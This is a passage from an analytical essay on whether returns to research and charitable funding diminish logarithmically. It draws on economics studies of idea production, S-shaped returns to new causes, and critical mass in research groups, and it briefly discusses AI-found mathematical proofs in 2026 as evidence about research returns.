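The box model gives some support to this. Cotton-Barratt writes tractability as:

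tractability = θ × p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance of eventual success, and θ is a correction for problems that nobody could plausibly solve yet. If p and θ are both 1, a doubling has a 30% chance of solving the problem when y is ten times the spending so far, and a 5% chance when y is a million times the spending so far. A 100,000-fold difference in the worst-case cost therefore changes tractability only sixfold. With p and θ still at 1, the chance falls below 1% only when y exceeds about 10^30 times the spending so far.

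But p and θ can be as small as you like. Perpetual motion has a tiny p because it is almost certainly impossible, and sending people to other stars has a tiny θ because nobody could do it soon. Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or whose returns are far from logarithmic. But a donor looking at an unfamiliar cause often can't tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

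Readers raised several objections to Kwa's argument, including that it might assume its own conclusion. Logarithmic returns imply that a given problem's tractability stays the same as its budget grows, but not that two different problems have similar tractability. To conclude that, Kwa needs the separate judgement that multiplying a problem's resources by 1,000 would usually achieve a lot.

Another objection used the example of a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without success. If the student has tried every method they know and can't learn new ones, they could reasonably put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours below 1%. Kwa replied that a research field is less likely to get stuck this way, since its members can learn new material. That seems right for most established fields, but less so when nobody knows what they would need to learn to solve the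 problem.

The most serious objection is that tractability depends on where people draw a problem's boundaries. Someone working on AI alignment today could define the problem as "solve AI alignment", meaning make AI systems reliably do what people intend, or as "solve whatever part of alignment researchers will finish by tomorrow". Today's work and resources are the same under either definition. But the first problem is vastly more important, so the second must be vastly more tractable, or the same work would have two different values.

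Lizka shows how someone could exploit this. Suppose a cause is vaccinating 100 people, and an advocate redefines it to include another 100,000 who are extremely hard to reach because they live in a war zone. The cause is now about 1,000 times as important and almost as neglected as before. If a scorer assumes that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, the cause looks at least ten times better, even though the next dollar will still go to the original 100 people. Lizka thinks this can also happen by accident when people compare a narrow problem with a broad, speculative one. Rough scores are safer for comparing two well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes.

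Even where Kwa's range holds, a 100-fold difference in tractability would cancel the advantage that logarithmic returns give a $10 million cause over a $1 billion one.

### When more thinking does better than logarithmic

Some research is more like looking for one very good idea than working through a list of problems. People generate many proposals, compare them and use the best. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) studies how the quality of the best idea improves with K, the number of ideas tried. After K independent tries, the chance that the next idea beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. How much better it will be depends on how quickly ideas become rarer as quality rises.

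| Distribution of idea quality | The best idea improves in proportion to | Gain from trying 1,000,000 ideas instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (a bell curve) | the square root of ln K | about 1.5 times |
| Exponential | ln K | about 2 times |
| Pareto, with β = 2 | the square root of K | about 32 times |

Returns are logarithmic only if idea quality follows an exponential distribution. With a bell curve, returns diminish even faster. With a Pareto distribution, they diminish much more slowly, because extremely good ideas are rare but good enough to be worth a long search. The value of the best idea then grows in proportion to K^(1/β), where a lower β means exceptional ideas are more common. In the curvature formula, this corresponds to η = 1 − 1/β, which is 0.5 when β is 2.

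Only people who can recognise the best idea get these gains. Giving a committee a million proposals won't help much if it can't tell a brilliant proposal from one that merely sounds brilliant.

Returns can also be better than logarithmic when researchers combine ideas. If each of N ingredients can be in a recipe or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, so one new ingredient doubles the number. Jones shows that if recipe quality is exponentially distributed, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to N, so returns to ingredients are constant.

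However, researchers still have to find the good recipes. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". If researchers have to test every recipe and each test costs the same, each new ingredient doubles the total cost, and returns to spending are logarithmic again. Researchers can do better only if they can rule out most of the bad combinations without testing them.

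Returns can remain logarithmic even with good judgement about what to skip. Suppose a planner looks several steps ahead and has 30 options at each step. Every extra step multiplies the work by 30, so the planner's foresight grows with the logarithm of effort. If experience lets the planner discard all but three options each time, the same effort reaches about three times as far ahead. But each extra step still triples the work, so doubling the effort still adds only a fixed number of steps.

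If a field's value depends on a few exceptional ideas, and its researchers can recognise them, the value of additional donations may fall more slowly than the logarithmic model implies as the field becomes crowded.

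## Does the evidence show that research progress is logarithmic?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for a logarithmic law in *Scientific Progress* (1978), starting from two trends. Resources for science had grown exponentially, while first-rate discoveries had arrived at a steady rate. Together these imply:

discoveries so far = (discoveries per year / growth rate) × ln(resources now / resources at the start)

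Suppose a field's budget grows by 7% a year, doubling about every ten years, while the field makes a steady 20 first-rate discoveries a year. Each doubling then comes with about 200 discoveries, however large the budget is.

"Resources" here has to mean total spending to date, not the annual budget. While spending grows by a steady percentage, the two stay in proportion, so the data fit either meaning. But if the logarithmic law held for annual budgets, a field whose budget stopped growing would never discover anything again.

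Cotton-Barratt, who predicted logarithmic returns from theory before learning of Rescher's work, thinks the match with the data supports the theory, but this support is weaker than it looks. Anything that grows linearly over time is a logarithmic function of anything that grows exponentially. Because research spending has grown exponentially, even the calendar year is a logarithmic function of it. Rescher would have seen the same trends if discoveries came at a steady pace for an unrelated reason, such as historians tending to call about the same number of discoveries "first-rate" in each decade.

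### Counting discoveries

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on 19th-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number. A logarithm fitted both sciences except in their early phases, when a square root fitted better.

Returns still diminish under a square-root law, but more slowly than under a logarithmic one. If a science grows from 100 contributors to 10,000, the number of first-rate contributors grows tenfold under a square-root law but only doubles under a logarithmic law that starts from a single contributor.

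The fit was loose even in the mature phases. The ratio between the logarithm of manpower and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated a lot, which Wagner-Döbler attributes to cycles in scientific progress. When he instead counted new formulas, theorems and axioms in 19th-century mathematics, he found constant or even increasing returns. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of eminent contributors is a good measure of a field's progress.

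Drug approvals follow the same pattern as Rescher's discoveries. Cotton-Barratt reports that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly linearly, while resources for drug development have grown exponentially. He adds that the depletion of the easiest drugs may not fully explain this. Regulators might have asked for larger trials, or new drugs might have had to compete with good, cheap old ones. A simple count also gives a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as a slightly better allergy pill.

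In *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, Gros looks at results that matter more directly to people. Life expectancy rose in a straight line for 170 years, and weather forecasts became more reliable over 50 years. Gros concludes that results are a "highly sublinear function" of resources, meaning they grow much more slowly than the resources used. A logarithm fits that description, but so do many other curves that flatten out. Life expectancy also depends on clean water, food and income, so only part of the rise is due to research.

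Patents are easier to count, but their average importance may change. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies, includes a 2017 analysis by Funk and Owen-Smith, which found that the average US patent became less disruptive between 1977 and 2005. They studied 2.9 million patents and measured disruptiveness by how often later patents cite a new patent without also citing the older work it built on. If disruptive patents are worth more, counting every patent equally would overestimate progress over that period.

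### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It defines "research productivity" as the percentage growth in output divided by the number of researchers. If raising crop yields by 2% a year used to take 100 researchers and now takes 1,000, research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten.

| Output | How fast it grew | Growth in research effort |
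|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Density kept doubling | More than 18-fold since the early 1970s |
| Soybean yields | About 1% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold for crops, depending on the measure |
| Corn yields | Roughly 3% a year, apparently slowing | As for soybeans |
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | 1.41% a year | 5.15% a year |

Productivity in the last row is total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

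For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. An OECD review notes that they measured research effort differently elsewhere. The number of articles is also a less natural measure of effort, because articles are partly a product of research. If scientists split the same work into more papers, research productivity appears to fall.

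The crop result has better support. According to the OECD review, other measures of technological progress in US agriculture also show a slowdown, and changes in climate or pests don't easily explain it.

Bloom and colleagues chose their cases mainly by whether they could find data on both an output and the research behind it. They left out the falling price of light, for example, because they couldn't work out how to add up research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. So their cases aren't a random sample of research, and they may overrepresent mature, well-measured industries relative to young fields.

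### Percentages or absolute amounts?

Research productivity in this sense can fall while each researcher achieves more in absolute terms. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it rose about a million-fold, so one doubling at the end of that period added about a million times as many transistors to a chip as one at the start. With 18 times as many researchers at work, each was adding about 58,000 times as many transistors as before.

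Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but questions why it should be the benchmark. *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) defends the measure by arguing that a discovery typically improves a technology by some percentage. A new technique that shrinks every transistor by 10% is one discovery, however many transistors are on the chip.

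Both sides can accept the same data, because they disagree about which quantity to call progress. Economists often summarise the data with a ratio called r, the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort, R. When both grow at constant rates, output is proportional to R^r. If the value of research is proportional to output, the curvature η is 1 − r. If each doubling of output is equally valuable, η is 1, whatever r is.

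For US productivity, r is about 0.27, so each doubling of research effort went with a 21% rise in productivity. If value is proportional to productivity, η is about 0.73. For chips, r is about 4.8, so each doubling of effort went with a 28-fold rise in density. If value is proportional to density, η is about −3.8, and returns rise steeply. But if each doubling of density is equally valuable, the same history implies logarithmic returns.

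The choice can also make returns look worse than logarithmic. Manufacturers often find that each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage, a pattern called an experience curve. Cotton-Barratt explains it by supposing that learning has logarithmic returns and that each breakthrough cuts costs by some percentage. If each doubling cuts a $100 cost by 20%, the first saves $20, the second $16 and the third $12.80. If returns are measured in dollars saved per unit, η is about 1.3. η would also be about 1.3 for research that cut deaths from a disease by 20% with each doubling.

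A donor has to decide whether they value absolute or percentage gains before asking how fast returns diminish. For deaths, the absolute number is the natural choice. For income, there is a good case for percentages. *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (Davidson, 2022), an Open Philanthropy estimate of the value of research, uses them. For transistors, neither measure is much use unless the donor knows what people will do with the transistors.

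### Crowding now and harder ideas later

Adding researchers can bring diminishing returns for two different reasons. They may duplicate each other's work this year, or they may use up easy ideas and leave harder ones for later years. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review ways of estimating an equation that separates the two:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort per year and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding among researchers working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles this year's progress if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as technology improves.

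*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes λ is 0.75, so 100 times as much research effort in one year speeds up progress about 30 times. Davidson uses the same figure but thinks anything from 0.4 to 1 could be right. Across that range, 100 times the effort would bring between 6 and 100 times the progress.

If λ is 0.75, doubling a field's effort for a single year cuts the marginal value of that year's effort by only 16%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. But the extra work also uses up ideas that later researchers would have found. Davidson estimates that each time US productivity doubles, new ideas become about five times as hard to find, even though researchers' tools have improved. This may be because the easiest ideas were found first, or because researchers now need to study for longer before they can contribute.

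In the long run, the equation has a logarithm built into it. If λ is 1 and β is positive, its solution is:

A^β = (starting A)^β + β × θ × total effort since the start

Once total effort is large, each doubling multiplies A by the same factor, so returns measured in percentages are logarithmic for any positive β. An economist who fits this equation to data can estimate how much each doubling achieves, but can't test whether another curve would fit better.

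Even the exponents are hard to estimate, because r equals λ/β on a path of steady growth, and different pairs of exponents give almost the same ratio. The three estimates in the table all rely on the US data that Bloom and colleagues collected.

| Estimate for US productivity | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 (assumed) | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Davidson | 0.75 (assumed) | 2.4 | 0.31 |
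| Erdil and colleagues | 1.33 (standard error 0.82) | 5.42 (standard error 2.51) | 0.25 |

Erdil and colleagues explain that their standard errors are so large because productivity and the number of researchers both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Their estimate of λ is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the data don't rule out that the number of researchers made no difference. *Estimating Idea Production* concludes that the evidence that research effort drove US productivity is "remarkably weak". If Erdil and colleagues assume that the number of researchers made some difference, their estimate of r is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06, which is fairly precise.

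Productivity depends on business practices, learning on the job and much else besides research. Davidson credits research with only 40% of productivity growth. If that is right, the simple ratio of growth rates falls from 0.27 to about 0.11.

Productivity is also uncertain, because economists infer it from a model instead of observing it directly. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004 and another that puts its growth close to zero. The two estimates use different figures for the size of China's economy. Research in China looks quite productive under the first estimate and worthless under the second.

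Computer chess offers cleaner data, because anyone can measure how much less computing a newer version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, needs to play as well as an older one. Erdil and colleagues estimate that r is 0.825 for Stockfish's progress between 2013 and 2024. The link between effort and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but they call it weak evidence because they can't correct for the effect of progress on effort. For example, programmers may be keener to join a project that is already going well. They also find that dividing one growth rate by the other, as in the US figure of 0.27, probably overestimates r substantially for chess.

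### Large fields and small ones

Most of this evidence comes from following one field or one economy over time, but someone choosing between causes wants to know whether an extra researcher achieves less in a large field than in a small one at the same date.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) reports that Johan Chu and James Evans found slower progress per researcher in fields with more researchers, even among equally mature fields. Comparing equally mature fields helps separate the effect of crowding from the loss of easy ideas. But large fields may differ from small ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle how much of the gap crowding causes. It also doesn't by itself show that the relationship is logarithmic.

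*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* models researchers who either advance knowledge or learn what others have already discovered. When a community grows, its frontier moves faster, so each member has to spend more time catching up. Progress per person falls even if good ideas never become scarce. The paper suggests this could account for some of the decline that Bloom and colleagues attribute to ideas getting harder to find.

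The explanation matters to a donor. If easy ideas have run out, progress stays hard even after people leave the field. But if researchers are struggling to keep up with each other's work, those who remain should become more productive when the field shrinks.

### Did the proofs of 2026 follow the old curve?

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's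 AI, Claude. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859.

Such a burst is compatible with a logarithmic law. It looks like a break with the past on a graph of solved problems against the number of mathematicians, but that graph leaves out the effort supplied by AI. Suppose that effort in mathematics had been growing by 4% a year, and that AI then supplied seven times as much effective effort as humans had ever put in. Total effort would have doubled three times. Under a logarithmic law, that would produce about as many results as 52 years at the old pace, however quickly the AI did the work.

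Suppose a field has spent $1 billion when a new method makes each dollar 100 times as effective. If returns to effective effort are logarithmic, the value of further spending changes as follows.

| Spent using the new method | Value of the next dollar, relative to just before the method arrived |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 times |
| $10 million | 50 times |
| $100 million | 9 times |
| $1 billion | about the same |

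At first, the new method makes a crowded field look neglected again. The advantage shrinks as people use the method, and the original $1 billion soon makes little difference. A donor who looked only at the field's total spending would not notice the opportunity or see when it had ended.

A new curve would have a different shape or yield a different number of results per doubling of effort. That might happen if many problems that are hard for humans were easy for AI, or if AI's proofs opened up new areas to study. Checking this would require data on how much computing went into each problem, including those the models failed to solve, which a list of famous successes can't provide. The Riemann hypothesis on its own is especially weak evidence about the curve's shape, because a single all-or-nothing problem can be solved after any amount of work.

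Something similar happened on a smaller scale with Stockfish, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues therefore had to use a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps. Such a model can fit the jump, but the number of people working on Stockfish doesn't explain why it came in that year.

Old estimates of r may not apply to research done by AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies AI systems that speed up AI research, uses the same ratio of growth rates. It measures research effort as a combination of human labour, computing for experiments and computing to run AI models, weighted by what each costs. The ratio equals the long-run return to research only while technology grows at a roughly constant rate, which, according to the paper, is unlikely to continue if AI greatly accelerates research.

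Crowding could be either milder or worse among AI researchers than among human ones. When a field hires more people, the later recruits may be less able than the first, but the thousandth copy of an AI model is as capable as the first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore suggests that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers. It also warns that research needs experiments and equipment, so extra AI thinking becomes less useful if those don't grow too. Pure mathematics needs very little equipment, so the proofs of 2026 are a poor guide to what AI will do for cancer research.

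Another limit is the time people have to check results. In the model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), better technology makes ambitious research cheaper to produce, but reviewers' time remains scarce. Progress then depends on how much verified research each hour of review yields, and another dollar spent on producing research may achieve little. This is less of a problem for the Riemann proof, which was written in a language that lets a computer check every step, but most fields have no comparable way to check results.

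### How well can the data pick out a logarithm?

Research effort in the United States grew roughly 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, or nearly five doublings. Different curves predict different gains from the fifth doubling.

| Curvature (η) | Gain from the fifth doubling, relative to the first |
|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | 16 times |
| 0.5 (square-root) | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 2 times |
| 1 (logarithmic) | the same |
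| 1.25 | half |

A 16-fold difference would be hard to miss, so the data on first-rate discoveries, drug approvals and percentage growth in productivity are strong evidence against constant returns, provided that research was driving the progress. The evidence for a logarithm over a square root is moderate at best. Wagner-Döbler compared the two directly, but only in two sciences during one century, and the square root fit better in those sciences' early years.

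The data can't reliably distinguish logarithmic returns (η = 1) from η = 0.75 or 1.25. Those curves differ by only a factor of two at the fifth doubling, while counting transistors instead of percentage improvements changed a chip researcher's apparent output by a factor of about a million. Yet the advantage of a $10 million cause over a $1 billion one is 100-fold if η is 1, 32-fold if it is 0.75, and 316-fold if it is 1.25.

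## When does extra money do more good instead of less?

Under the formula k/R^η, the first money does the most good whenever η is above zero. In some work, though, early money achieves almost nothing, later money achieves more and more, and returns diminish only after that. People call these returns S-shaped because a graph of total good against spending looks like a stretched S. While a cause is on the lower part of the S, each extra dollar does more good than the one before.

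### Why the first money may achieve little

Šimčikas looked into three causes that almost nobody worked on: fish used as bait, fish released into lakes for anglers to catch, and rodents fed to pet snakes. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas explains why this neglect, which at first seemed purely an advantage, is also a disadvantage. Nobody has gathered the basic knowledge, so a new organisation has to do it. All its employees are beginners, with no mentors to learn from. They also have to persuade people who have never heard of the problem to care about it. By contrast, a funder who wants another suicide hotline can pay an organisation that already knows how to run one.

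Set-up costs are lower when a new cause can reuse more from older ones. A commenter suggested that campaigners could reuse the methods of other animal campaigns. Šimčikas replied that corporate campaigns wouldn't transfer well, because they need companies whose customers care about animals and that could meet the campaign's demand without going bankrupt. Lobbying for new laws might transfer, though, and animal charities already have an audience. Šimčikas considers set-up costs only a minor argument against starting something new, since early work also shows how promising a cause is. For the same reason, 80,000 Hours isn't sure that returns increase even at very small scales.

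Research can be another set-up cost. Suppose breeders need $20 million to develop a drought-resistant crop and can then supply each farmer with seed for $10. The first $20 million helps nobody, and after that every $1 million helps 100,000 farmers. *Darwinian reallocations and the origins of aggregate increasing returns to scale* (Baqaee and Sangani, 2021) gives fixed costs as one reason larger markets can be more efficient, since firms spread those costs over more units. Growth can also help a small organisation by letting its staff specialise. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that economies of scale outweigh diminishing returns while an organisation is small, so the fifth employee can easily have more impact than the fourth.

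In politics, the benefit often arrives all at once. Suppose a bill has 45 votes and needs 51, and a campaign can win over one member of parliament per $1 million. The first $5 million changes nothing, the sixth million passes the bill, and a seventh adds nothing. Côté and Steuwer's objection to charity evaluators applies here, because the benefits don't vary continuously with spending.

Movements can become more effective as people join. *Concave and convex altruism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a social network, where each new user can connect with everyone already there. Ten people can form 45 pairs and 20 people can form 190, so doubling the membership more than quadruples the possible connections. A large protest may also attract people who would never have joined a small one. These gains stop once a movement has recruited most of the people who might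 join, or once members can't keep up with more contacts.

Other projects are worth little until they are finished. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems". Its examples include eliminating an infectious disease, developing a vaccine, and making advanced AI safe, if an almost correct design would still be disastrous. The essay argues that if a project needs a fixed amount of work, every hour is worth the same, whether it comes first or last, so diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. That is a fair way to divide the credit after a project succeeds, but it is less useful to a donor beforehand, because the first hour is worthless if nobody ever pays for the last. Many real projects also do some good even if they are never finished. For example, a campaign that fails to eliminate a disease may still prevent many cases.

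### A worked S-shaped curve

A simple formula for S-shaped returns is:

share of the problem solved = R² / (K² + R²)

Here R is the field's total spending and K is the amount that would solve half the problem. The table uses K = $100 million.

| Spending so far | Share of the problem solved | Extra share solved by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.01% |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.2% |
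| $58 million | 25% | 0.65% |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| $300 million | 90% | 0.06% |

Extra money does the most good when a cause has about $58 million in funding, at which point researchers or campaigners have solved a quarter of the problem. Another $1 million does about three times as much good at that level as it would at $10 million. Someone who assumed logarithmic returns would expect extra money to do nearly six times as much good at $10 million. So the most neglected cause isn't necessarily the best one, even when causes are identical in every other way.

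Neglectedness is still informative at the other end of the curve. An extra dollar does more than three times as much good in a cause with $10 million as in one with $300 million, though logarithmic returns would make it 30 times as much. An extra dollar does the same amount of good in a cause with $10 million as in one with about $180 million, and it does more good at any funding level in between.

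On this curve, η depends only on the share of the problem that people have already solved:

η = 4 × share solved − 1

It starts at −1, reaches 0 when a quarter of the problem is solved, and approaches 3 as the problem nears a complete solution. Returns are logarithmic only when half the problem is solved. A donor who knows a field's budget but has no idea of K can't tell whether the next dollar will do more or less good than the last one.

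### What a small donor can miss

Suppose the cause in the table has received nothing so far, while every $1 million given to a rival cause solves 0.3% of an equally important problem. A donor with $1 million could solve 0.01% of the first problem or 0.3% of the rival one, and so chooses the rival. If 100 donors reason this way, they solve 30% of the rival problem. If they had all given to the first cause, they would have solved half of that problem. They made the worse choice as a group even though each donor correctly estimated what the next $1 million would do.

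The group needs at least $33 million for the new cause to be the better option, so a few donors who agree aren't enough. *Concave and convex altruism* suggests borrowing a method from crowdfunding sites, where people pledge money to a project and get it back if the project doesn't reach its target.

A group can also spread its money too thinly. With $100 million, it could solve 50% of one such problem or 20% of each of two. With $200 million, it should split the money, because it could solve 50% of each problem instead of 80% of one. Šimčikas similarly warns against creating too many new causes with high set-up costs.

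Rising returns can even make gambling worthwhile. On the same curve, $10 million solves about 1% of the problem and $20 million solves 3.8%. A funder with $10 million who cares only about the expected result should accept a double-or-nothing bet with more than a 26% chance of winning. Such a bet at roulette has nearly a 50% chance. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, sees this as one reason for donor lotteries, in which small donors pool their money and a random draw decides who allocates it all. Investigating charities properly takes about as much work for a small donation as for a large one, so the work is more worthwhile for the winner.

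Shulman doubts, however, that the overall returns to effective altruist spending look like this. One reason is that thresholds within projects can disappear at the level of a field. Suppose a field has 50 possible projects, each of which achieves nothing until it has received $1 million. A donor with $50,000 faces a threshold in every project, but a funder with $20 million can pay for the 20 best, with each additional $1 million doing slightly less good than the last.

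The size of the planned investment therefore matters as well as the size of the field. A commenter on Šimčikas's post proposed scoring causes by what an extra investment of a stated amount would achieve, instead of one extra dollar. *Concave and convex altruism* has a similar rule for projects that need a lot of money before they achieve much. The rule is to estimate the best result that is reasonably possible, the cost of a serious attempt and its chance of success, then divide the expected good by the whole cost. Start-up investors think in much the same way.

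### Known and unknown thresholds

A threshold matters most when people know roughly where it is. Suppose a campaign achieves nothing until it has spent enough to win. The table shows the chance that the next $1 million wins it, as judged before the campaign begins, under three beliefs about the cost of winning.

| Belief about the cost of winning | After $2 million | After $9 million | After $18 million |
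|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $10 million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| About $10 million (a bell curve, with a two-thirds chance of $7–13 million) | 0.6% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Anything from $1 million to $100 million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 8.8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The last row shows Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty, in which expected returns diminish smoothly. With the bell curve, uncertainty smooths the sudden jump into an S-shaped curve, and early money still has low expected returns.

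People can also know a rule exactly without knowing how close they are to meeting it. If the campaigners for the bill think it is equally likely to have any number of votes from 40 to 50, each of their first 11 converts has a 1 in 11 chance of being decisive, so returns are constant up to the eleventh.

Cotton-Barratt uses COVID vaccines to show when uncertainty about cost doesn't justify using the logarithmic model. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so measured by spending, the problem was as neglected as it could be. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given the world an appreciable chance of solving it, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not, because $2 million couldn't pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Nobody knew the exact cost, but it was clearly far above $2 million.

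Early money can still do a lot of good if it attracts later money. On the S-shaped curve, the first $1 million directly solves only 0.01% of the problem. If it also adds one percentage point to the chance that other people will give $100 million, it solves another 0.5% in expectation, or 50 times as much. Cotton-Barratt thinks this effect can restore something like logarithmic returns for many new problems. It couldn't for COVID vaccines, because governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first researchers did, as the United States did through Operation Warp Speed. An early grant might still have brought a vaccine forward slightly.

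Early money is therefore most valuable when later funding is possible but not assured. A project that never attracts other donors stays below its threshold, and the first donor makes little difference if the others would have given anyway.

### Do research groups need a critical mass?

Universities often justify merging small research groups by saying a group needs a "critical mass". Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, tried to measure it. In their model, a group's strength comes from its individual members and the links between pairs of them. The number of links grows faster than the number of people, so quality per person rises with size. Once the group is too large for everyone to talk to everyone else, it splits into subgroups, and quality per person levels off or rises more slowly.

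They tested the model on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels graded the research of university groups. Quality per person rose with group size up to about 12 or 13 researchers in applied mathematics, 25 in physics and 41 in medical sciences. Pure mathematics showed no such breakpoint, perhaps because pure mathematicians tend to work alone or in pairs.

In a follow-up, *Statistics of statisticians*, Kenna and Berche (2011) fitted the model to groups in statistics and operational research. Multiplying their estimate of quality per person by group size gives the group's total, and the value of each new member is the increase in that total. The sixth researcher adds about 36 points, the seventeenth adds 78, and each one after the eighteenth adds 51, so returns rise and then drop to a steady level. The tenth researcher adds about as much as one more person in a large group.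 Kenna and Berche call the size at which this happens the critical mass, and they put it at 9, give or take 3. They say there is no size at which quality suddenly improves.

They also describe groups below the critical mass as vulnerable to extinction, but their data come from a single assessment and can't show which groups died out. Their model always makes the critical mass exactly half the breakpoint, so it isn't a separate measurement.

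The breakpoint is uncertain. For statistics, the model with a breakpoint explains 60% of the variation in quality, while a logarithmic curve without one explains 58%. A test couldn't rule out that quality rises at the same rate on both sides of the breakpoint. The estimate also depends on leaving out the largest group, a joint entry by two universities that scored poorly. Kenna and Berche left engineering out of their main study because they found no clear pattern there.

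Even a reliable link between group size and quality wouldn't prove that adding people improves research, because good groups find it easier to raise money and hire. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens, but argue that it can't be the main cause, because quality would then keep rising with size until it reached the maximum. That argument isn't conclusive, since universities might stop expanding good departments for other reasons, such as a limited number of students to teach.

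Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, found no sign of rising returns at the scale of a single lab. They asked 398 leaders of UK life-science labs how many people worked for them and counted the papers each lab had published in five years. Labs twice as large published only about 48% more papers, but each extra member added about 1.9 papers, whatever the lab's size. Papers per person fell with size mainly because a lab has only one leader, who seems to account for far more papers than anyone else. Cook and colleagues also write that earlier claims of an optimal group size have "limited statistical support".

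The two results don't directly conflict. Kenna and Berche studied the quality of work by groups of academic staff, while Cook and colleagues counted papers from individual labs. A department might benefit from having more lab leaders who can talk to each other, even if a bigger lab is no more productive per person.

*Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017), a wider review, also found mixed results. It identified 42 studies that each reported a single overall finding on the effect of scale.

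| Finding | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Increasing returns | 15 |
| Diminishing returns | 9 |
| Constant returns | 7 |
| Rising, then falling | 3 |
| Unclear | 8 |

Increasing returns were most common in studies of whole universities and research institutes. But the result can depend on what researchers count. One study in the review found diminishing returns when it measured papers and increasing returns when it measured citations. Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues recommend that funders decide case by case whether to concentrate money or spread it out.

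In *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance*, Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) found no critical mass that a region had to reach before it could dominate a field. They tracked where scientists moved over several decades in research on semiconductors, embryonic stem cells and the internet. Regions with more scientists attracted more newcomers, but less than proportionally. In semiconductors, ten times as many scientists attracted about six times as many newcomers. Regions that started early tended to stay ahead, although China later overtook California in semiconductor research after a deliberate national effort. The study measures where scientists go, which is only indirectly related to how much good they do there.

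### Returns in young fields

If new causes have set-up costs, young research fields should become more productive as they grow. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) compared the number of papers published each year in six young fields with the number of authors who entered each field that year.

| Field | Papers per year when the number of new authors doubles |
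|---|---|
| Quantum computing, from the mid-1990s | 2.6 times |
| Carbon nanotubes | 2.5 times |
| Cosmological inflation (the early expansion of the universe) | 2.4 times |
| Cosmic strings (possible defects in space from the early universe) | 2.2 times |
| Quantum computing, before the mid-1990s | 2 times |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.8 times |
| Prions (proteins that cause diseases such as BSE) | 1.7 times |

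Papers grew faster than new authors in physics and technology, and more slowly in the two medical fields. So being new doesn't guarantee that a field will have rising returns. Quantum computing switched from constant to rising returns around when its annual intake of new authors reached 1,000. Bettencourt and colleagues link the change to new algorithms and experiments that opened up the field. If they are right, 1,000 new authors a year might not have been enough without those discoveries.

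The method probably overstates the gains from growth because it counts only authors new to the field, while those who joined earlier keep publishing. As a field accumulates experienced researchers, papers per new author can rise even if nobody becomes more productive. Bettencourt and colleagues also did not adjust for the importance of papers. They suggest that heavy funding may explain some of the growth in nanotechnology.

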